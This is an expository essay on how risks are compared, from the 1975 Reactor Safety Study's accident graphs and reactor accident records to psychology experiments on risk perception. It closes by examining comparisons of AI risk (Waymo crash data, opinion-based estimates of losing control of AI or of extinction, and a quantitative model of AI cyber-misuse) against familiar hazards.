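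The accident is no test of the plotted curve, which begins at ten deaths. The study estimated that only one core melt in 170 would kill ten or more people, so a melt with no early deaths would be the usual result even if the correct figure were one in 20. US reactors will not provide enough experience to test the estimate soon. There are 94 operable reactors, according to World Nuclear Association's *United States*, and at that number they would take about 160 more years to reach a total of 20,000 reactor-years.

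### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than core melts, so they provide more data. The Lewis group had recommended studying them, and in the summer of 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do so, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Minarick and Kukielka published the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have been steps towards severe core damage. For each one, they estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed.

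Adding these chances and dividing by the years of operation gave 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate. Three Mile Island accounted for about half the total. The other main contributors were the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California.

Minarick and Kukielka's report was controversial, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because its estimate of the frequency of severe core damage was so high. Its preface warned that the estimate might be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high, and that the difference from the Reactor Safety Study might not be statistically significant. The study had estimated the frequency of core melt instead, and a core can suffer severe damage without melting completely. Many of the report's failure rates for individual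 systems were within a factor of ten of the study's. This agreement supports the study's data on parts more than its overall accident frequency.

Plants also changed after Three Mile Island. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covered 1980 and 1981, found a lower average frequency of severe core damage. The high estimate may therefore have been reasonable for the 1970s but too high for later years.

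### Counting accidents worldwide

Power reactors worldwide have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. At the study's rate, they should have had one core melt. The number they have actually had depends on the definition:

- **Three accidents:** The World Nuclear Association counts Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima once each in 18,500 reactor-years, or 1 in about 6,200.
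- **Four meltdowns:** WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, counts the reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, all at the top of the international severity scale. Over 20,000 reactor-years, that is 1 in 5,000.
- **Five reactors:** The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, adds Three Mile Island and uses close to 15,000 reactor-years, which gives 1 in 3,000.
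- **Ten core-damage events:** Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes less severe accidents but counts Fukushima once. Its rate is 1 in 1,900.

The Reactor Safety Study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so a fair test should leave out Chernobyl, which had a very different Soviet design. That leaves accidents at two sites, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The study's estimate implies slightly less than one, and if it were right, the chance of two or more would be about one in four. Counting the four damaged reactors separately makes the result look much less likely, but the three at Fukushima failed from one cause and are not independent evidence. The true rate for such reactors was probably a few times higher than the study's estimate, but still within its stated upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

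Past rates may also be a poor guide to the future if the industry learns from accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. They used lists from a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes none. They warned that more than one melt could occur within a decade. No melts occurred through 2025, but at their estimated rate there was about a 30% chance of having none in that time.

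*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by their cost in dollars instead of by the official severity scale, so it could use more than three times as many events as studies based on the scale alone. According to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 accidents and found that accident frequency had fallen substantially. But the researchers thought that accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century. For accidents as costly as Three Mile Island, which they put at about $10 billion, the interval was 10 to 20 years.

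### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the harms on the graphs

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and burned for days. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid power on March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three cores then melted.

| Harm | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Place in the 1975 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | About 30 workers and firefighters | None from radiation | Figures 1-1 and 1-2, for the public only |
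| Later cancer deaths | 4,000 to 16,000 projected | Probably too few to detect | None |
| Deaths linked to evacuation | No reliable count | More than 2,300, including some from other hardships | None |
| Land closed | About 1,100 square miles at first | About 440 square miles at the peak | Only as a cost in Figure 1-3 |
| Cost outside the plant | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 billion | Figure 1-3 |
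| Cost of the wrecked plant | Billions of dollars | About $55 billion | None |

Neither of the world's two worst reactor accidents caused a known early radiation death among the public, so neither would appear on the graphs, which counted those deaths. Chernobyl released a huge amount of radioactivity, and the authorities did not evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat for about 36 hours. The fire carried much of the radioactivity high into the air, which may have spared people close to the plant.

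The cancer projections for Chernobyl differ mainly in whom they cover. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer later projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Both figures are within the range of latent deaths the Reactor Safety Study calculated for large accidents.

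At Fukushima, the evacuation probably killed far more people than the radiation will. Moving frail patients, interrupting their care and keeping people away from home for years all contributed. Local authorities have certified more than 2,300 such deaths in the prefecture, although some were due to the earthquake and tsunami. The Reactor Safety Study modeled evacuation only as a way of saving lives. It also did not estimate the higher rates of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder that Visualizing Energy notes among people who live through a nuclear disaster.

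A fair comparison has to count deaths the same way for every hazard. If Hurricane Maria belongs above 1,000 deaths because of its 2,975 excess deaths, Fukushima probably belongs there too because of its evacuation deaths. Counting only direct deaths lowers Katrina's toll to 520 and Fukushima's to zero.

The property-damage curve was the least accurate. The study's worst case was $14 billion of damage (more than $80 billion in today's money) and 290 square miles of closed land, and Fukushima exceeded both. The study estimated that such an accident would happen once in a billion reactor-years, but the world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 by then. Three reactors contributed to the damage, and Japan aimed to clean the land to a stricter standard than the study assumed, which added to the cost. These differences could explain why the cost was several times higher than the study's worst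 case, but they could hardly explain why the frequency estimate was wrong by a factor of many thousands.

The reactors at Fukushima were American designs similar to Peach Bottom, which the study had analysed. The study had anticipated both the long power cut and the weakness of the small containment. But it dismissed tidal waves as a "negligible" risk because coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves expected. Fukushima had also been designed for an expected wave height, and the 2011 tsunami was more than twice that height.

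### Later calculations of early deaths

The NRC's next major estimates of accident consequences were higher. In 1982 Sandia calculated the worst results for individual plant sites, and CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, reproduces the figures. They include 19,000 early deaths for Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, almost six times the Reactor Safety Study's maximum. For the two units at Arkansas Nuclear One, the figures were 1,190 and 2,100 early deaths, with property damage of $68 billion and $85 billion. These are peak values for very unfavourable conditions and don't show how often such accidents would happen.

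Later research greatly lowered the estimates of early deaths. The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, re-examined Surry and Peach Bottom and found that the accidents it modelled would develop more slowly and release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had assumed. People nearby would usually have time to leave, and the risk of early death would be essentially zero.

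If that is right, the 1975 reactor curve was too high for the one kind of death it plotted. The new analysis covered only selected accidents at one reactor at a time and assumed that almost everyone nearby would evacuate. It did not estimate land contamination or economic losses, and at Fukushima both had exceeded the 1975 study's worst case.

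## What experiments show about reading risk comparisons

The Lewis review criticized the Executive Summary's soothing tone without measuring how readers reacted to it. Few if any experiments have tested the 1975 graphs. Psychologists have instead studied how people judge the danger of nuclear power and how they respond to short written comparisons and simple tables. These materials are closer to the summary's table of individual risks than to its logarithmic curves. The experiments also came later, so they cannot show whether the summary changed anyone's mind in 1975.

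### Average years and disastrous years

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Their article *Rating the Risks* describes how respondents gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest. Members of a local Active Club put it eighth, and a group of experts judged it much less risky than any of the lay groups did.

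The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, as if "risk" meant deaths per year, but the laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. For nuclear power, most or all of the difference seemed to come from the disasters that people imagined. The researchers had asked for the number of deaths in an average year and a multiplier for the next year if it were disastrous. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25% implied at least 100,000.

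*Rating the Risks* contrasts these "extreme estimates" with the Reactor Safety Study's worst case of 3,300 deaths, which leaves out latent cancer deaths. A respondent who included those could answer 40,000 based on the study's own cancer estimate, or 200,000 based on the Lewis group's higher one, without exceeding what specialists considered possible. Respondents also had to assume that the year was disastrous, so their answers don't show how likely they thought such a year was.

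Other answers did go well beyond the specialists' estimates. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that many opponents of nuclear power expected the accident they imagined to happen within their lifetimes and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people.

The respondents also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents rated them as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the expected deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

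Most of the nine qualities varied together, and two factors summarised them: how much people dread a risk and how unknown it seems. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) found the same two factors in an online survey of 382 people about 24 activities, nine of them new to the list. The pattern was clear in the averages but only modest in individuals' answers, so it describes how people on average see the differences between hazards better than how any one person sees them.

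The original samples were narrow. Most of the data in *Images of disaster*, a related article from 1979, came from surveys at the University of Oregon and among League members in Eugene, and the researchers did not sample the general public. The percentages above therefore cannot be taken as American opinion. Still, disasters were important in these answers, which supports the decision by Rasmussen's team to plot the size of accidents instead of giving only an average.

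### Why small numbers need a reference point

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual for chemical plant managers, gives an example of why a comparison can help. Most people know how long three feet is, but few have any feeling for a lifetime risk of 0.047.

Experiments support the first half of the argument, that people handle unfamiliar frequencies badly. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The wording of a question can matter even more. Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked one group how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die of it, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die, and the average answer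 was 4,800, or 6 in every 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same death rate, but their average answers differed by a factor of more than 60.

Giving people a reference number changes their estimates but doesn't always improve them. In the 1978 experiments, one group learned that motor vehicles killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. Another group learned that electrocution killed about 1,000. Both numbers were accurate, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. Whoever chooses the reference number therefore has some influence over people's estimates.

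The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond to it. A car trip in the United States had about one chance in 3.5 million of ending in death, which makes wearing a seat belt seem hardly worthwhile. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance was about 1 in 100. In a small pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. Similarly, "once in 30,000 years" and "one chance in 1,000 over the life of the plants" describe the same frequency of reactor accidents with ten or more deaths, but the second probably sounds more serious.

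### Ranking comparisons by how acceptable they are

The Chemical Manufacturers Association commissioned the 1988 manual to help plant managers explain pollution to their neighbours. The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks. A high-ranking comparison should seem relevant even to a sceptical listener, while a low-ranking one is likely to look like an attempt to settle in advance whether the risk is acceptable. The last column of the table, which is not from the manual, applies the ranks to reactors.

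| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example for reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as different people estimate it | The study's core-melt estimate and the utilities' lower one |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk elsewhere | A nuclear plant and a coal plant of the same size |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one cause and all causes of the same harm | Cancers from an accident and all cancers in the region |
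| 4 | Risk and cost or benefit, workers and neighbours, other causes of the same illness | Cancers from an accident and from medical X-rays |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Reactors and hurricanes, air crashes or meteorites |

All three of the 1975 graphs fall into the lowest rank. The manual warns that such comparisons can severely damage a speaker's credibility. Its standard bad example is a manager who tells people at a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than their drive there. Listeners will also take this to mean that they ought to accept the smaller risk and that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Neither conclusion follows, because drivers choose their risk and benefit from taking it.

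The ranking came from its three authors' experience, not from experiments. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four diverse groups to rate how acceptable they found the manual's 14 examples of statements that the manager of an imaginary ethylene oxide plant might make. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking. People even rated the comparison with unrelated risks fairly favourably.

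Slovic and Covello, who had helped write the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). The paper acknowledged that earlier criticism of unrelated comparisons might have been misplaced, but gave reasons for caution. The test used a single scenario, in which the community was concerned but calm. In the statement about unrelated risks, the imaginary manager also half-apologized by saying he wanted only to put the size of the risk in context, whereas many real comparisons imply that people should accept the risk.

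Branden Johnson tested the objection about the setting in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). He had more than 200 New Jersey residents rate the same 14 statements, using the original scenario and a new one in which the plant was local and the townspeople were in conflict with it and did not know the manager. The ratings did not match the manual's ranking in either scenario. Living near industry or often worrying about pollution made no difference. More than half of the ratings were positive, and people disagreed so much about the order that a single ranking may not exist.

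These two tests are good evidence against the ranking as a general rule. They are weaker evidence that unrelated comparisons are harmless, because participants read about an angry meeting rather than attending one. In a later note on the manual by Covello and colleagues, Sandman concedes that research has not confirmed all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions" but maintains that the advice about the worst comparisons "holds firm". Neither test supports him on that. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) also called such comparisons unpopular, citing the "anecdotal experience" of people who had used them, although he had worked on the 1990 test. However, he was describing comparisons chosen to win an argument, and the tested statement was carefully written to avoid doing that.

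The 1975 summary falls between the two, because it compared unrelated hazards but disclaimed any judgement about whether the risks were acceptable. Nobody has tested how much such a disclaimer changes the graphs' effect on readers.

### Whether a comparison informs or persuades

A statement can be acceptable to readers and still misinform them, so ratings of acceptability cannot detect numerical errors. One of the manual's examples puts the risk of death from lightning at no less than 140 times the cancer risk from the imaginary plant. If the cancer risk is 0.007 cases among 3,500 people over 70 years, as most of the examples assume, the 160 lightning deaths of 1969 imply a ratio of only about 28.

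Slovic and colleagues came closer to measuring how a comparison affects people's judgement. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper and asked them to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit over asbestos in a school. All learned that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. They then rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and decided whether the supplier was guilty of exposing the school to unreasonable risk.

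| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate, a table of comparisons and a reassuring expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that, plus an expert who criticised the comparisons | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The table of comparisons included smoking (88,000 deaths per million), diet drinks with saccharin (170), peanut butter (11) and living in a brick house (4). A risk of less than one in four million seemed moderate to people who saw it without comparisons, and more than half of them convicted the company. That result is a good argument for providing comparisons of some kind.

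The third row shows that criticism could easily weaken the effect. The critic said that average readings might miss brief periods of high exposure, that a small risk needs some benefit to justify it, and that children do not choose their school. These objections brought the rating back to 3.53 and the guilty verdicts almost back to their original level.

The researchers also showed the table to the first group after it had answered. When the members rated the risk again, 21 of the 30 lowered their estimate, nobody raised it, and the average fell to 2.13. Yet only two people changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. For these jurors, learning that a risk was small was largely separate from agreeing that the company could impose it. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a comparison can inform people without persuading them. However, the groups were small, and answering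 the same question twice may itself prompt people to change their answers.

The second group's results are harder to interpret because the table came with a statement from an expert that he would have no concern about sending his own family to the school. The fall in guilty verdicts could be due to his opinion as much as to the numbers. The experiment also did not test comprehension, for example by asking jurors to rank the hazards, so it cannot show how much of the table anyone understood.

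To be informed, people need facts that are useful as well as understandable. Fischhoff describes a method by a researcher named Merz for finding the useful ones. Merz modelled the choice facing patients who might have an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and calculated that only a few of its many possible side effects could change a sensible patient's decision. By that standard, the 1981 comparison of coal and nuclear plants is more useful than the 1975 graphs, which can at most give a sense of scale.

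Johnson (2002) pointed out in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* that people had promoted and criticised risk comparisons far more than they had tested them.

### Missing causes and uncertainty ranges

Readers also have to judge what a comparison leaves out, and an experiment with fault trees suggests they do this badly. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". For a second group, the researchers removed three main branches, which should have raised "other" to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. If readers of the 1975 graphs behaved the same way, a footnote about latent cancers would not have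 led them to raise the reactor curve nearly enough.

Slovic and colleagues argued in 1980 that single estimates inspire too much confidence when the facts are uncertain, and that omitting uncertainty ranges is one of the easily corrected faults. Fischhoff was less sure that readers would welcome ranges. He wrote that people used to confident experts might mistake an honest range for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as another's.

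More recent experiments suggest that this danger is small, at least for ordinary statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, and others read the same figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning. The second group recognised that the figure was less certain, but their trust in it and its source was only slightly lower, mostly when the warning was in words.

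The result favours printing a range, but reactor accidents are a harder case because their frequencies came from a model, whereas statisticians can measure immigration. The experiments measured trust and perceived uncertainty but did not test whether people could use overlapping ranges to decide which of two hazards was more frequent.

A range helps readers only if it is wide enough, and specialists tend to make theirs too narrow. Slovic and colleagues reported that when people give limits they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value falls outside those limits 20% to 50% of the time. They said the Reactor Safety Study used the same procedure to set its limits on the chance of a core melt. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of including the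 true height, but none of the seven ranges included it.

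## Comparing AI risk with familiar hazards

Researchers, companies and campaigners now compare the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with car crashes, reactor accidents, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Like the 1975 graphs, these comparisons can put numbers of very different quality side by side. The table sorts some of them by the evidence for the AI risk.

| Evidence for AI | Comparison | Source of the AI number |
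|---|---|---|
| Counted | Driverless cars and human drivers | Reported crashes divided by miles driven |
| Extended | Driverless cars on roads or in cities outside the record | The same counts, assumed to hold elsewhere |
| Modelled | Cybercrime with and without AI | Estimates for each step of an attack |
| Judged | Loss of control over AI and reactor accidents; extinction by AI and by asteroid | Personal opinion |
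| No number | Extinction by AI, pandemics and nuclear war | A statement about priorities |

The Reactor Safety Study's 1975 graphs had four faults worth looking for in any comparison of AI risk with familiar hazards. They left out most of the expected deaths on one side of the comparison, understated the uncertainty, did not reliably mark where records ended and estimates began, and suggested that a small risk was acceptable.

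### Driverless cars and human drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison based on counted crashes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

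| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small count. The formula that Rasmussen's team used for rare disasters gives a range of 0.8 to 7.8 for the true average number of serious crashes over this distance, so the reduction would be between 87% and 99%. Waymo shows 95% intervals on its charts but not beside its headline percentages.

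Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by company researchers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

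Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also checked the result in *Rise of the machines*, but they adjusted the robotaxi figures instead of the human ones. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

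The two methods depend on different assumptions, so their similar results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often. The difference varies by city, however. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, on a small sample.

The size of the advantage also depends on which harm one counts. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo calls its robotaxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The factor is about 3 for the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 5.6 for injury crashes in Waymo's data and 19 for serious ones.

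There is no reliable figure for how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, because Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected over Waymo's distance, and only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower.

Empty cars lower the injury rate because their crashes involve fewer people who could be hurt. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. If their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, the injury rate would have been about 40% higher, but still only about a quarter of the human rate.

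### Which drivers to compare them with

A baseline of average human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that it shows how people actually drive, not how well they could drive, and consider it legitimate to compare against either. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter baseline that Waymo also uses, an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never impaired. Waymo can compare its software with this driver in reconstructed conflicts, but not in crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired.

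In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that robotaxis would replace New York's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, who they said were 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire fleet. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes was about 67% lower.

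The alarming result depended on very few crashes. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports three for Waymo and 16 for the for-hire fleet. By the same formula as before, with three Waymo crashes the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.9, even if the for-hire rate were exact. According to an editor's note added to the article, the researchers have retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data.

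Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" but still asks for a comparison with for-hire drivers. That request is reasonable, even though the original numbers were flawed. If professional drivers are safer than average, replacing them will prevent fewer injuries than Waymo's standard comparison implies.

### Beyond the roads in the record

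Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order is consistent with the 95% reduction, because the comparison included no freeway miles. But applying the 95% figure to all driving extends the record into conditions it does not cover, much as the 1975 team extended its curves beyond the largest recorded disasters.

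The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because each version has too few miles on its own, and it notes that recent driving makes up most of the total. Even so, the newest version always has the shortest record. The statistical intervals assume that crashes happen independently at a steady rate, but one faulty update could affect the whole fleet at once.

The figures also don't support claims about robotaxis in general. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and so can include every company. This shows which kinds of crashes are relatively common, but not how often cars crash.

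Waymo says its comparison does not establish that the cars are "safe enough", and that it decides this separately before releasing software. Teoh and his colleagues likewise write that a lower crash rate does not make a deployment safe. An objection in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* is that a drug company could not excuse a death in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is strongest for pedestrians, who did not agree to take part. It explains why fewer crashes overall may not settle whether a company should be allowed to test the cars on public roads, though it doesn't show that the cars do more harm than good.

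### A reactor standard and opinions about AI

The evidence on AI risk is much weaker than the evidence on nuclear power risk. In December 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on the Future of Life Institute's safety index of AI companies. He asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He said they admitted that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

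Russell compared a target with opinions. No company has derived such a risk from failure rates or from a record of past losses of control. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported another opinion, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. His estimate is better informed than most because of his work, but it is still an opinion rather than a measurement.

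The reactor side of the comparison is also weaker than it appears. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. Russell's figure, 1 in 100 million, is 1,000 times stricter than the second benchmark. Designers have calculated values near Russell's for some newer reactors, but operating experience could not confirm values anywhere near that low. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths was equally small and could not be tested either.

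A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's target and 1,000 times the regulator's benchmark for a large release. If someone states a 10% risk without giving a period, neither ratio can be calculated.

Most core melts would cause no early deaths, while losing control of a very capable AI could threaten everyone. This is a good reason to require that loss of control be less frequent than core melts. Russell's target is therefore defensible as a proposal, though reactors are not currently required to meet it. He also made his judgement about acceptable risk openly, unlike the Executive Summary.

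His conclusion would hold even if the opinions overstated the risk by a factor of 1,000, because a risk 1,000 times lower than 1% a year would still be 1,000 times his target. But the opinions could be wrong by much more than that, in either direction, because there is no record to check them against.

### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

A reassuring comparison has the same weakness. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is said to have called AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The remark circulates mainly in lists of personal estimates, usually beside a figure of less than 0.01%.

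Craters and counts of asteroids suggest that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about one chance in a million per century. Astronomers have found almost all near-Earth asteroids of that size and know of none that will hit in the next century. It is less certain how many people would survive the aftermath of an impact.

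There is no comparable model for AI risk. The two versions of LeCun's view do not match, because 0.01% is one in 10,000, or 100 times the asteroid risk per century. His asteroid comparison makes most sense as a way of saying that the danger is too small to worry about.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same reference point and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten from AI, making the AI risk 100,000 times larger. His definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Almost all of the disagreement between the two men is about AI. Using the well-studied asteroid risk makes both comparisons look more exact but adds no evidence about AI.

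Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. The Reactor Safety Study gave its accident probabilities a wider margin, a factor of 5, even though it had data on pumps, valves and weather. LeCun's figure lies far outside Ord's range, which suggests that a factor of 3 greatly understates the disagreement among specialists.

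The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They gave no numbers and did not say that the three were equally likely. A less likely danger can deserve the same priority if its consequences are worse.

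The evidence for the three also differs. Pandemics have killed millions of people many times, nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and extinction by AI is a prediction about technology that people are still developing. A reader could easily take the statement as treating all three alike. The statement avoids false precision, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on each.

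### Building a number for AI risk

Some researchers are trying to replace opinions about the whole risk with estimates of its parts, as Rasmussen's team did. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

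Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The team estimated each quantity without AI and then with AI that could complete particular tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Both estimates measure the same harm in dollars, so the comparison avoids one of the main faults of the 1975 graphs.

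The team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate values for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and nine took part. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the thousands of numbers in the other models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. As in the reactor study, a computer then drew random values from the ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

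On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the result would be too low by a factor of 37. In the published comparison, the human experts' estimate of AI's effect on total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

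AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The team explained that the simulated experts said AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and that they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than they did without AI. Removing the small chance of enormous damage lowers the average, even if the most likely outcome stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the shape of the ranges the language model produced.

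Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their uncertainty ranges generally widen as AI becomes more capable. The models also leave out how defenders might respond, which could make the damage estimates too high. The simulated experts were cautious, which could make the estimates too low. Even the figures without AI are uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal successful attacks.

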